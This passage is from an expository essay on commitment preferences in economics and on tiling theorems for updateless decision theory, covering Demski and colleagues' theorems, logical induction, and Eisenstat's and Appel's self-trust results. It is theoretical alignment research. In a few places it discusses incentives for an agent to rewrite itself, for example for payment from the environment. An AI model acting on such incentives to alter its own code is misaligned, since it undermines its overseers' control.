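We can't tell why someone restricts her later options just by seeing her do it. Economists investigate the reason by asking how she ranks *menus*, which are sets of options from which she will choose later. If she knows what she will want and expects no trouble choosing it, she values a menu as much as its best item, so adding a worse item makes no difference to her.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who never mind a larger menu and sometimes want one. Such a person may prefer a menu of fish and lamb to a menu of fish alone and also to a menu of lamb alone. Kreps proved that, under mild conditions, she ranks menus as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, write his formula in this way, where s stands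 for a possible future taste and U(b, s) for the worth of item b to someone with that taste:

value of a menu = sum over s of [ max over b in the menu of U(b, s) ]

As in Good's theorem, the maximum is inside the sum, because the later self will know her taste when she chooses. We can't tell from the ranking exactly which tastes she has in mind, since different collections of tastes can produce the same ranking. Dekel and colleagues remove most of this ambiguity by letting menus contain lotteries over dishes. They also allow for people who sometimes dislike a larger menu, and identify from the rankings when a person wants flexibility and when she wants commitment.

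Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, studied the wish for commitment. Their example is a woman who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She wants the vegetarian dish but knows that at lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She may prefer a vegetarian restaurant to one that serves both, even if she would resist the hamburger, because resisting is unpleasant. They give the value of a menu as:

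value of a menu = max over x of [ u(x) + v(x) ] − max over y of v(y)

Both maxima range over the items on the menu. The term u is how good each dish is when it is the only one available, and v is how tempting it is. Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 2 and v = 2. The vegetarian restaurant is then worth 5 and a hamburger stand is worth 2. At a restaurant that serves both, she orders the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger lowers the value by 2, so the restaurant is worth 3. If the hamburger's temptation rises to 4, she orders the hamburger, and the restaurant is worth only 2, the same as the hamburger stand.

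Gul and Pesendorfer distinguish their account from Strotz's, in which the morning self and the lunchtime self have different preferences and neither self's preferences count as more truly the person's. In Gul and Pesendorfer's account, the person's preferences stay the same throughout, and temptation makes her worse off. But the two accounts predict the same behaviour when the temptation is too strong to resist.

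### Wanting something else and wanting the same thing

Gul and Pesendorfer's main assumption, *Set Betweenness*, is that a menu combining two others ranks between them or ties with one of them. The restaurant that serves both dishes is therefore at most as good as the vegetarian restaurant and at least as good as the hamburger stand. Strotz's consistent planner also satisfies this assumption when she ranks two single options and the menu that contains both, because she values the menu as highly as the option she knows she will choose from it.

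The caterer violates it. Suppose the fishmonger starts taking orders. Committing to fish is then worth 10 to her and committing to lamb is worth 8, but keeping both on the menu is worth only 6.8. An agent with this ranking would rather commit to the worse option than leave the choice open, and a foreseen change of taste can't explain why. If the caterer expected lamb to tempt her some of the time, the menu would be worth a weighted average of 10 and 8, which is never below 8.

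The caterer's dealings with the client produce both kinds of departure. The menu is better than either item alone when pleasing the guests matters more than matching the wine, as in Kreps's account, and worse than either when matching the wine matters more. Her goals and the information she will receive in the morning are the same in both cases.

A ranking of menus is good evidence of her motive but doesn't prove it. Gul and Pesendorfer grant that a combined menu could be worse than either of its parts if temptations add up, and Dekel and colleagues note that people may find a long menu harder to think about. Changing the circumstances helps separate these explanations. If the wine stops mattering, the caterer leaves the choice of dish open, but the woman who craves hamburgers still avoids them because she never had anything to prepare.

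The two motives also differ in how the later self regards the commitment. Tomorrow the collector will want her bottle back and would pay her friend to release it. The caterer at the market will be glad to keep the order for lamb, because she can work out from it that she chose red wine.

Knowing the later choice affects the motives in opposite ways. The collector leaves the bottle with her friend because she knows exactly what she would otherwise do tomorrow. With the same knowledge, the caterer would have no reason to phone the butcher.

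## What must an agent believe to leave its later choice free?

The caterer would leave the choice of dish open if she knew which one she was going to buy, but under the Vingean principle an account of self-trust can't assume that she knows. Demski and colleagues prove three theorems about when a UDT agent has no motive to modify itself. As far as they know, nobody had published a tiling theorem for UDT before.

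All three theorems show that the agent does not *strictly* prefer any self-modification. The agent may still be indifferent, as the caterer would be about ordering lamb she was certain to buy anyway.

### One calculation for the whole policy

Theorem 1 is about UDT 1.1, which optimises the whole policy at once. If E(u | X) is the agent's expected utility supposing that X is true, then UDT 1.1 follows this rule:

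policy = argmax over π of E(u | my policy is π)

Demski and colleagues compare policies with and without self-modifications by defining each policy's *effective policy*, the behaviour an outsider would see. To find it, they replace a self-modifying action with the matching action that changes nothing inside the agent, write into the policy the entry that the self-modification would have forced, and repeat until no self-modifying actions remain. Suppose an agent's policy in the button game is "on the first turn, press red and rewrite myself to press red next time; on the second turn, press green". The rewrite overrides the second entry, so the effective policy is to press red twice. The framework excludes problems in which two actions keep rewriting each other, because the procedure would never end.

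The theorem assumes only *Policy Fairness*, under which two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Every policy that contains a self-modification has an effective policy that contains none, and by Policy Fairness the two have the same expected utility. A self-modifying policy therefore can't be better than every policy that doesn't modify the agent. In the button game, pressing red and forcing a second red by self-modification is worth $5, the same as pressing red twice without it. UDT 1.1 rejects both policies and presses green twice.

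Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single maximisation has already settled every entry, so no agent-moment has to trust another. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, notes that once the algorithm has found and remembered the best policy, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again. On its second turn, the agent only has to look up what to press. If it reruns the calculation instead, it gets the same policy, still without any real thinking about its other agent-moments.

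The single maximisation also takes far too much computation. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, the first post in a series on turning UDT into a usable algorithm, estimates how much for an agent that receives an observation and takes an action at each of several steps. With two possible observations and two possible actions per step, three steps give 7 situations in which the agent might have to act, and so 128 policies. Five steps give about two billion policies, and ten steps give a 308-digit number. There is no general shortcut, because for any policy one can invent an environment that rewards only that policy. An agent that decides as it goes would compare only two actions at each of the ten steps.

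### UDT 1.0 and Policy Coordination

UDT 1.0 decides in that way, using this rule for whatever observation o it faces:

action on o = argmax over a of E(u | on o, I do a)

This saving means giving up coordination, even for agents that don't forget. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example without memory erasure. An experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. UDT 1.1 always takes the $20. UDT 1.0 takes the $10 if it is more than two-thirds sure that its counterpart would too, the same threshold as in the button game.

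A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to rule out such cases. Theorem 2 does so with an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. Suppose that some policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy:

E(u | my policy is π) ≥ E(u | my policy is my actual one)

Then on every observation o, the action that π prescribes must also look at least as good by itself as the action the agent actually takes:

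E(u | on o, I do what π prescribes) ≥ E(u | on o, I do what I actually do)

If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. To prove this, suppose that it does on some observation. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is worth the same as its actual policy. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's action on that observation looks at least as good as the self-modification. But the effective policy contains no self-modifications, so the agent has an action that looks at least as good and doesn't modify it, which contradicts the supposition.

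The agent that fixes red in the button game violates Policy Coordination. If it thinks a later green press is 40% likely, it values pressing red and forcing a second red at 5. The effective policy, pressing red twice, is also worth 5. Policy Coordination would then require the agent to value a plain red press, which leaves the later press free, at 5 or more. The agent values it at only 3, because it expects a mismatch 40% of the time.

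The assumption is stronger than it looks. UDT 1.0 already takes the action that scores highest on each observation, so if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions can only tie with the agent's own. In effect, the agent has to believe that choosing one action at a time never leads it to a worse plan. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". It comes close to assuming the conclusion, and it doesn't explain how the agent's way of deciding could give it a reason to trust itself.

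### The five assumptions of Theorem 3

Theorem 3 replaces Policy Coordination with more specific assumptions, including three about how the agent decides. In the formulas below, "now" is what the agent does on its present observation and "later" is what it does on another. As before, w(a, b) is its expected utility if it does a now and b later.

Two ways of describing the later action are important. The *joint argmax* is the later action that belongs to the best pair of actions:

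joint = argmax over b of [ max over a of w(a, b) ]

The *solo argmax* is the later action that looks best when the agent considers that action alone, without settling what it does now. This is the one that UDT 1.0 takes:

solo = argmax over b of E(u | later = b)

An agent can know that one of these descriptions applies to its later action without knowing which action that is. Similarly, a diner who orders "the cheapest bottle on the list" may not know whether the wine is red or white, and so may not know what food to order with it.

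*Limited Self-Modification* restricts what the agent can do to itself. Each self-modifying action m forces exactly one policy-point, on an observation other than the one the agent faces now. The action it forces, f, can't itself be a self-modification:

m forces only (later observation, f)

*Fine-Grained Fairness* is the assumption that the button game has already used to value such a modification:

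E(u | now = m) = w(twin of m, f)

*Faith in Joint Argmax* compares the description with the actual actions. For any set of present actions the agent might consider, knowing only that its later action will be the joint argmax must be worth at least as much as the best pair:

max over a of E(u | now = a, later = joint) ≥ max over a and b of w(a, b)

On the left, the agent chooses its present action knowing only a description of its later one, while on the right it chooses both specific actions.

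*Action Coordination* connects the two descriptions. The agent must be certain that the later action that will look best alone is also the one that belongs to the best pair:

probability that solo = joint is 1

The maximum inside "joint" ranges here only over present actions that don't modify the agent, as it will throughout the proof.

*Knowledge of Decision Procedure* is the agent's certainty that it will follow UDT 1.0:

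probability that later = solo is 1

The agent doesn't have to know what the rule will pick, so this assumption is compatible with the Vingean principle. Skyrms's compulsive loser, who expects to pick the worst act, doesn't satisfy the assumption.

### The proof

The proof starts with the value of an arbitrary self-modification m and shows that leaving the later choice free is worth at least as much.

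E(u | now = m) = w(twin of m, f)

This is Fine-Grained Fairness. Limited Self-Modification ensures that there is only one forced action f to consider, and that f doesn't set off further modifications.

≤ max over a of w(a, f)

The agent may now replace the twin with the present action that is worth most when combined with f. The twin is one of the available actions, so the best of them can't be worth less, whatever the agent believes.

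≤ max over a and b of w(a, b)

The agent may also replace f with a better later action. Again, this follows from the definition of a maximum. The value on this line is the largest number in the table, so a modification that fixes a second-best action has a lower value.

≤ max over a of E(u | now = a, later = joint)

To leave its later choice free, the agent must believe an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Up to now, the agent has compared actions by name. From here on, it knows its later action only by a description, and the assumption guarantees that it loses nothing by not knowing which action fits that description.

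= max over a of E(u | now = a, later = solo)

By Action Coordination, the agent is certain that both descriptions pick out the same action, so it can use either.

= max over a of E(u | now = a)

The agent was already certain, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure, that its later action would be the solo argmax. Supposing something it is already certain of changes nothing, so we can drop the condition. The last line is the value of acting now and leaving the later choice free. Since m could have been any self-modification, the agent doesn't strictly prefer any of them to leaving the later choice free.

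The last four lines show that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later choice free as by picking the best pair, which is more than the theorem needs. An agent with these beliefs uses UDT 1.0 but expects to coordinate any two of its choices as well as UDT 1.1 would. Theorem 2 assumed that good plans would look good one action at a time. Here the agent's confidence comes from separate beliefs about what its decision rule selects for and whether it will follow the rule, so we can ask whether a realistic agent could hold each belief.

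### How the proof fails in the button game

The table shows the last four lines of the proof for four agents in the button game, followed by the values of the two possible modifications. As in the earlier calculations, the probabilities don't depend on which button the agent presses now. The first three agents satisfy Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, but they differ in how sure they are that the joint argmax is green. The fourth knows that the joint argmax is green but expects its later self to press red.

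| | Sure that joint is green | 70% sure | 40% sure | Knows joint is green, expects a later red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair, chosen by name | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Knowing only "later = joint" | 10 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Knowing only "later = solo" | 10 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Leaving the later press free | 10 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Fixing green | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixing red | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent in the first column has all the beliefs that Theorem 3 requires, and neither modification is worth more to it than leaving the press free.

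The agent that is 70% sure presses green now and expects $10 with probability 0.7. Knowing only the description is therefore worth $7, while the best pair is worth $10, so Faith in Joint Argmax fails by $3. An agent with only two buttons could find the best pair at a glance, but the table can stand for a problem with thousands of actions, where the agent has everything it needs to find the best pair but hasn't yet done the calculation. Demski and colleagues call this *computational uncertainty*, and others call it logical uncertainty.

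This agent would gain $3 by fixing green if it could. It wouldn't fix red, because that is worth $5 and leaving the press free is worth $7. So even when an assumption of the theorem fails, the agent may have no motive to use the modifications available to it. But if two red presses paid $9, it would prefer to fix red, since leaving the press free would still be worth only $7. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once and the steps after it are exact equalities, so if that assumption fails by $3, a modification can look at most $3 better to the agent than leaving the press free.

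When the agent is only 40% sure, Faith in Joint Argmax fails by 6. Leaving the press free is then worth 4, less than the 5 it gets from fixing red, so the agent prefers the worse fixed choice. It is certain that its later self will choose the jointly best action, but it can't use that fact without knowing which action that is.

The last column shows a case where only Action Coordination fails. Suppose the later agent-moment assigns a probability of only 0.2 to the first press having been green. It then values green at 2 and red at 4, so it presses red, even though the best joint choice is for both to press green. If the first agent-moment can foresee this, it presses red to match and gets 5. It would prefer to fix the later press as green, which would give it 10. Fixing the later press as red gains it nothing, because its later self will press red anyway.

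The first agent-moment will want to fix red only if it is also unsure what its later self will do. It might know that green is the joint argmax but think there is only a 40% chance that green will look best to its later self. Faith in Joint Argmax then holds, but leaving the press free is worth 4 again, so the agent fixes red. The caterer who orders the lamb likewise knows that fish with white wine is the best pair, but she is only 60% sure that her solo argmax will be fish.

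Action Coordination depends on what the agent believes, so it also fails in the earlier case where both agent-moments put the chance of green at 40%, even though the later one would have pressed green.

The caterer whose client rings in the morning also fails Action Coordination, but she has no doubt about her own behaviour. As before, pleasing the guests adds 6 and matching the wine adds 10. A request for fish and a request for lamb are different observations, so her policy has an entry for each. Suppose she orders red wine tonight and fixes one entry, so that she buys lamb even if the guests ask for fish. The dinner is then worth 10 if they ask for fish and 16 if they ask for lamb, or 13 on average. If she leaves that entry free, she will buy whatever they ask for, and the dinner will be worth 11 on average with either wine.

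The joint argmax after a request for fish is therefore lamb. But she knows tonight that her solo argmax will be fish, because she won't remember the wine when the request comes. By fixing the entry, she gets the same 13 that UDT 1.1 would have found by comparing whole policies. Phoning the butcher would fix both entries at once, which Limited Self-Modification doesn't allow.

If Knowledge of Decision Procedure fails, the agent can have the same motive. Suppose it knows that UDT 1.0 would press green on the second turn but thinks there is a 10% chance that a fault will make it press red instead. Leaving the press free is worth $9, so it would gain $1 by fixing green. If two red presses paid $9.50, it would even rather fix red than leave the press free. If the world pays the agent for rewriting itself, Fine-Grained Fairness fails, and the agent might modify itself just for the payment.

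### An earlier version of the theorem

Demski and colleagues give an earlier variant of Theorem 3 in an appendix. It has a simpler assumption about argmax, called *Faith in Argmax*, in which the agent considers one choice at a time. Suppose it already knows one of its actions, a. Learning that its later action will be the best response to a must be worth at least as much as learning which action that is:

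E(u | now = a, later = the best response to a) ≥ max over b of w(a, b)

The variant makes up for this with a much stronger assumption about coordination, *Naive Action Coordination*, which requires the agent to be certain that learning what it does on one observation would never change which action is best on another.

The button game can't satisfy Naive Action Coordination under any beliefs, because the best press, green or red, is the one that matches the other press. The caterer's case can't satisfy it either, because the best dish depends on the wine. Naive Action Coordination therefore rules out most of the cases in which an agent would want to know its later choice. The Action Coordination of Theorem 3 allows such cases, as long as the agent is certain that it will find its part of the best pair.

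The variant also concludes that a self-modification is never worth more than its twin, while Theorem 3 concludes that it is never worth more than the best action that doesn't modify the agent. The variant's conclusion is false for the agent that is 70% sure of a later green press, because that agent values fixing red at 5 and the twin, a plain red press, at only 1.5. Theorem 3's conclusion still holds for this agent, because it can also press green, with an expected value of 7. Demski and colleagues consider the later version an improvement.

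### Limits of the theorem

Demski and colleagues describe all these results as mathematical sketches, published in preliminary form for others to develop. The proof of Theorem 3 still refers to two of its assumptions by other names, "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and "Weak Action Coordination".

They also call the limits on self-modification severe. A real program that edits its source code would usually change its behaviour in many situations at once. It might also install a new decision rule, or a routine that makes further edits. Limited Self-Modification excludes all of these. The framework also has no modifications that inspect the current policy and then decide what to change, such as "if I am going to press red next time, make it green". An agent that satisfies every assumption of Theorem 3 therefore has no motive to change any one entry on its own, but it might still want to change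 several together.

For example, suppose a game pays $10 for three green presses, $5 for three red presses and nothing for a mixture. An agent that expects to press red on all three turns gains nothing by forcing one later press to be green, because the other later press would still be red. It would have to force both to get the $10. A theorem that covers only one policy-point at a time doesn't apply to the incentive to force both.

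Demski and colleagues expect that the restriction could be relaxed a good deal, but that some limits will remain. An agent that learns from experience can't find out how good a permanent change to itself is, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

Another difficulty is that the agent has to assign probabilities to facts about its own probabilities. Both descriptions of the later action contain expected utilities, and the agent has to calculate an expected utility supposing that one of these descriptions is true. If it has to know all its own probabilities exactly, it can run into contradictions. An example is the sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the agent gives it 30%, the sentence is true, and an agent that knows its own probabilities can see that. If it gives the sentence 80%, it can likewise see that the sentence is false.

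Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a framework in 2013 that avoids such contradictions by limiting what an agent can know about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues think working within this framework could improve the theorem. But no real computer could carry out the calculations the framework requires, so even the improved theorem would remain somewhat unrealistic.

### Knowing the value of an unknown move

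The most serious weakness that Demski and colleagues find in their own theorem is Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires the agent's estimate of the description's value to be at least as high as the actual maximum. It would be harmless to require only that the agent know an argmax reaches the maximum, whatever the maximum is, since that is true by definition. They compare the stronger requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Theorem 3 technically satisfies the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't have to predict its later action. But the agent has to judge the quality of that action as well as if it could predict it, which they consider almost a violation.

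An agent meets the demand easily if it knows all the values w(a, b) and can compare them at once, because it can then work out which action the joint argmax is. The description and the name then give it the same information, so Faith in Joint Argmax holds with both sides equal. But such an agent knows its part of the best pair in advance and, by the other assumptions, knows that it will act on it. The Vingean principle was meant to cover agents that can't work out their action in advance.

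An overconfident agent also satisfies Faith in Joint Argmax, which sets no upper limit on how highly the agent may value the description. The agent in the first column of the table is certain that its later press will be green, but it may be mistaken. It presses green and leaves the later press free, so it gets nothing if its later self presses red. Theorem 3 guarantees that this agent won't want to interfere with its later self, but not that leaving the later press free is the right choice.

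If the agent had only the later decision to make, Faith in Joint Argmax would require little more than the confidence we can have in a strong chess program whose moves we can't predict. But the agent must also choose its present action before it knows the later one, and still get as much from the two actions together as if it had known.

The agent's loss therefore depends on its present options as well as its doubts. Suppose the wine merchant also stocks a rosé that would make the dinner worth 9 with either dish. Leaving the dish open is then worth at least 9 to the caterer, however unsure she is about what she will buy. The best pair is worth 10, so she would still order the fish in advance if the fishmonger took orders, but she would no longer phone the butcher for a dinner worth 8.

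## Can an agent learn to trust its later choice, or be told what it will be?

Faith in Joint Argmax requires a good estimate of what an unknown later choice will be worth, and an agent might get one from experience. Suppose the caterer has cooked two hundred dinners, each from a different menu. Each time she ordered the wine in the evening and chose the dish the next morning, and the dinners averaged 9.5 out of 10. She can't tell what she will buy for the next menu, but she has reason to expect a dinner worth about 9.5 if she goes on as usual, which is better than phoning the butcher for one worth 8.

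She has learned the value of her choices without learning to predict them. Similarly, an agent that is unsure of its own computations has to assign probabilities to facts it could work out but hasn't, and improve those probabilities over time.

### How a logical inductor works

A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that does this for mathematical claims. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced it in 2016. It works like a stock market in which a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%.

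Each trader is a computer program with a rule for what to buy and sell at any given prices. Every day, a theorem prover settles a few more claims and a few more traders join. The algorithm then looks for prices at which the traders as a group could gain almost nothing, however the open claims turn out, and uses these prices as its beliefs for the day. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

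About a tenth of claims of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" seem to be true. If the inductor kept pricing these claims at 20 cents for digits nobody has computed yet, a trader could sell every one and profit forever. The price of each claim therefore has to settle near 10 cents until the theorem prover reaches that digit.

If an agent is a program, "I will press green on day 1,000" is a mathematical claim about what that program will output. A logical inductor can assign it a probability, as it can for any other mathematical claim. If a fast program could spot a pattern in the agent's choices, some trader in the inductor's simulated market will profit from betting on that pattern until the probabilities reflect it.

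The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a *Dutch Book*, that is certain to lose money overall. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as you do. This assumption is hard to apply to computational uncertainty, because a bookmaker can take your money just by calculating for longer. Logical induction therefore requires only that an agent not be exploitable by strategies that are short to describe and quick to run.

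The market can also handle claims about its own prices. For example, it can price a series of sentences, one for each day, of the form "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". The inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents, and it can't reliably tell whether a given day's price is above or below that. It therefore avoids the contradiction faced by an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly.

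These guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

### Trusting oneself for a fixed number of steps

Sam Eisenstat used logical induction to prove a tiling result, which Alex Appel wrote up together with an account of why it is hard to extend. In Eisenstat's setting, the agent chooses 0 or 1 every day, and its utility depends on the whole endless sequence of its choices. Later choices matter less and less, so the result rescales each day's utilities to keep the stakes from fading to nothing. The agent chooses 0 if

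E(past actions, then 0, then whatever I do later) ≥ E(past actions, then 1, then whatever I do later)

and otherwise chooses 1. It doesn't know what it will do later, so that part of the calculation is only a description.

The main assumption is that the agent's action comes to have the same expected utility under a description as it has by name:

E(past actions, then whatever I do) ≈ E(past actions, then the specific action I take today, then whatever I do later)

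The sign ≈ means that the gap shrinks to zero as the days pass. If the agent's best action looks worth 0.7, the agent must eventually expect 0.7 from itself as well. This plays the same role as Faith in Joint Argmax in the proof for UDT 1.0, but here the agent can acquire it through the market. If a share in "I take an action" costs 60 cents and a share in the action the agent is about to take costs 70, a trader can buy the 60-cent share and sell the 70-cent one. Once the agent has acted, both shares pay the same amount, so the trader keeps the difference. Repeated trades like this push the two prices together.

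Under this assumption, Eisenstat's result shows that the agent comes to trust itself over any rival procedure B whose actions are quick to compute. In the long run, the agent never expects to do better by handing control to B for a fixed number of steps than by keeping control.

The proof for a single step is that the agent's unnamed action is worth as much as the action it actually takes, which by the agent's own rule is worth at least as much as B's. The proof adds a step by having the agent consider following B today and deciding tomorrow whether to continue. The value the agent assigns to this plan today matches the value it expects to assign tomorrow, when it will again rank its own action at least as high as B's.

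The assumption is more demanding than the argument about traders suggests, because it must also hold after the agent has spent several days following B, and a trader can't collect on bets about a past that never happened. It can also fail altogether. Suppose the environment simulates the agent, gives 0 for the action the agent takes, and would have given 1 for the other. The agent can calculate from its record what the other action would have earned, so it comes to value each action at 0.5. But it expects 0 from "I take an action". If the environment would keep simulating the old program after a rewrite, the agent has a strong reason to rewrite itself.

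The agent also learns to take both boxes in repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem. When it recalculates past rounds in this way, it finds that taking both boxes would have earned $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the predictor had put in it. The result therefore doesn't cover most of the problems for which people developed updateless decision theory.

The agent must also be able to list B's actions in advance. The proof replaces "what B does" with an explicit list of 0s and 1s, which is impossible if B's actions depend on the agent's own future prices, and usually impractical if they depend on the surroundings. The caterer could learn in this way to trust herself over a calendar that lists lamb for odd dates and fish for even ones, but she couldn't use the theorem to compare herself with a rival cook who decides after walking round the market. Appel considers this a severe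 restriction that avoids nearly all the hard parts of tiling.

Forgetting also weakens the result. Eisenstat's traders can see everything the agent has done. If the agent remembers only its last few actions and assumes it acted as usual before that, its self-trust extends only as far as its memory. A later self that has forgotten a switch to B will judge its situation as if the switch had never happened, so the earlier self can't rely on its judgment. The caterer is in this position when she predicts what she will think at the market, because by then she will have lost track of the wine.

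### The swimmer and the receding island

Eisenstat's agent trusts itself for a fixed number of steps, but not for a number that grows as it learns. The main assumption has to hold after every possible sequence of recent actions, and the number of sequences doubles with each step, reaching 1,024 at ten steps and more than a million at twenty. If the agent kept extending its plans, each extension would add conditions, and there might never be a time when enough of them held at once.

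Appel compares this to a swimmer who wants to reach a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but he doesn't fully trust himself, at each stroke, to keep going rather than decide, for some unknown reason, to drown. So he stays ashore, even though he would rather be on the island.

Small doubts build up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching the island is worth 10, staying ashore is worth 4 and drowning is worth 0.

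| Steps to the island | Trust in each step | Chance of arriving | Value of setting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 37% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 90% | 9.0 |

A swimmer who has 99% trust in each of the 100 steps to an island has only about 37% trust in the whole swim, so he stays ashore. If his trust in each step rises to 99.9%, his trust in the whole swim rises to about 90% and he sets out. But if the island is by then 1,000 steps away, the figure is back to about 37% and he still stays ashore. An agent can therefore learn to trust each of its steps almost completely and still never trust itself to finish, if the number of steps grows as fast as its doubt about each one shrinks.

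The swimmer also has a motive to settle his later choices in advance. If a boat will take him to a nearer island worth 5 and leave him no more choices to make, he takes the boat. He would do even better if he could commit himself to keep swimming.

### Copying a policy instead of becoming it

In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, from 2018, Appel tried to avoid long chains of trust by looking only one step ahead. Each program in this model outputs an action and the program that will choose next, which may be the same program. Appel looked for conditions under which a program that maximises expected utility will always hand over to another maximiser, and arrived at four assumptions.

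Abstract and concrete expected utility have to agree, as in Eisenstat's result. If the agent is going to take action 4, "I take an action" must be worth the same as "I take action 4". Appel's agent is evidential, so it treats each action as evidence about the world. This helps against the environment that punishes whatever the agent does. If the agent supposes that it picks 0, it expects the environment to have predicted 0, and the same holds for 1. It therefore values both actions at 0 and also expects 0 from "I take an action".

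The environment has to be fair, which means that an action's expected outcome must not get worse when we learn that this particular agent takes it.

*Strategy stealing* has to be possible. For every policy the agent might hand over to, the next maximiser must be able to compute what that policy would do and do the same.

Finally, the agent has to trust its next estimate even when it supposes a further fact, such as which action it will take. Appel calls this assumption "emphatically false in general" but thinks it is plausible for facts that the later self is certain to know when it makes the estimate.

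If all four assumptions hold and the agent settles ties in favour of maximisers, a maximiser will always choose a maximiser as its successor. The next maximiser could copy the move any other successor would make, so by its own estimate it would do at least as well. The present agent trusts that estimate, so no other successor can look strictly better to it.

Appel explains the need for strategy stealing with a fair environment that rewards you for performing the hamster dance. You are fairly sure you remember the steps. Another policy performs them correctly, but you don't know its next move. To put numbers on it, suppose the correct move earns 10 and you think it is 80% likely to be "arm left". Moving your arm left then has an expected reward of 8, while turning yourself into the dance policy earns 10. If you could compute the policy's next move, you would copy it, earn the 10 and keep choosing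 for yourself.

Being unable to predict a policy's moves is thus a reason to become it, provided you know the moves are good. The caterer commits to lamb because she knows what it is and can prepare for it. The dancer has nothing to prepare, so she can adopt a policy that she trusts but can't predict. The caterer would keep her freedom to choose if she could also calculate her own later choice, and the dancer would keep hers if she could calculate the other policy's.

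The argument fails for an agent that explores, which means sometimes taking an action it doesn't rank highest to learn what happens. But an agent that never explores can't reliably judge the actions it never takes. Appel was also dissatisfied because the proof needs exact equalities, and a logical inductor satisfies the relevant equalities only in the limit.

Alex Mennen, whose earlier work with Linda Linsefors inspired Demski and colleagues' approach to tiling for UDT 1.0, raised several objections in the comments. One was that the fairness assumption was redundant, because the environment already treats all agents alike if utility depends only on the sequence of actions. Appel replied that the environment might contain a built-in prediction of what a maximiser does. Any program that outputs a given sequence would then get the same score, but learning that the maximiser chooses a certain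 action would still change what the agent expects that action to earn. Mennen accepted this.

Mennen also doubted that a logical inductor could satisfy the assumption that it trusts its next estimate, because it never becomes certain of a true claim that its theorem prover can't settle. He proposed a weaker condition, in which the agent expects its later estimate *given* a fact to match its present estimate given that fact. Appel answered that the proof needs the agent to suppose the fact first and then ask what its later self will estimate, but only for facts such as "I take action x on day n". Mennen pointed out that the later self must then learn the fact on day n itself, not just eventually, and Appel agreed. Appel also said that he had become less confident in the assumption for facts in general.

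They also disagreed about what the agent should search through. Mennen argued that sequences of actions are easier to search than programs, since early actions largely determine the utility and the agent can ignore the distant ones. Appel had in mind a limited set of programs that are sure to finish in reasonable time, to which the agent could add more later. Mennen replied that every program in such a set might be far from the best. The proof doesn't address this objection, because it shows only that the agent won't prefer a successor from among those it considers.

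### Learning while deciding by the prior

Appel's agents act on their latest beliefs, but a UDT agent acts on its prior. If that prior is a logical inductor's first set of prices, the agent will make commitments based on beliefs that could be almost anything, and learning can't help because the agent doesn't act on what it has learned.

Demski and colleagues want a UDT agent to act as if it had updated its beliefs whenever that is to its advantage. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely. Omega tosses the coin a few times in front of you before the toss that counts, and UDT 1.1 uses these practice tosses exactly when Omega does. Suppose that on tails Omega gives you $100 if you would have paid $10 on heads after seeing the same practice tosses. You should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay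 only if heads is less likely than 10 in 11. Suppose instead that Omega gives you the $100 with a probability equal to your chance of paying, averaged over every set of practice tosses you might have seen. UDT 1.1 then ignores the practice tosses and always pays.

To get similar behaviour under computational uncertainty, the agent has to treat its own thinking as a source of observations. An ordinary logical inductor can't do this, because a sentence that lists all its current prices is too long to have a price itself. Eisenstat has suggested a modification, *Bayesian logical induction*, that gives such sentences probabilities, so the agent can treat tomorrow's prices as future observations. Today's price for a claim must then be the average of the prices the agent thinks it may have tomorrow. If 80% and 40% are equally likely, today's price must be 60%.

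This is not yet enough for a tiling theorem. Demski and Martín Soto built a version of UDT on logical induction in 2023, but Demski and colleagues say it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. They conjecture that Bayesian logical induction would do better with some further conditions. One such condition is that an agent that believes a general rule should also believe its instances, even those too long for the market to price.

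An agent that does act on its updated beliefs is easier to study. The profile of Abram Demski by MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project on when one logical inductor of this kind should trust another. One represents the scientific and philosophical progress of humans, and the other represents the progress of AI.

### Errors that shrink on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is an attempt to show that an agent without perfect knowledge of its own calculations can learn to trust itself. The note lists no author, date or publisher and shows no sign of peer review. It cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it must have been written after that.

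An error in Faith in Joint Argmax passes straight through the proof of Theorem 3, as the button game showed. The note extends this to the agent's other beliefs about its decision rule:

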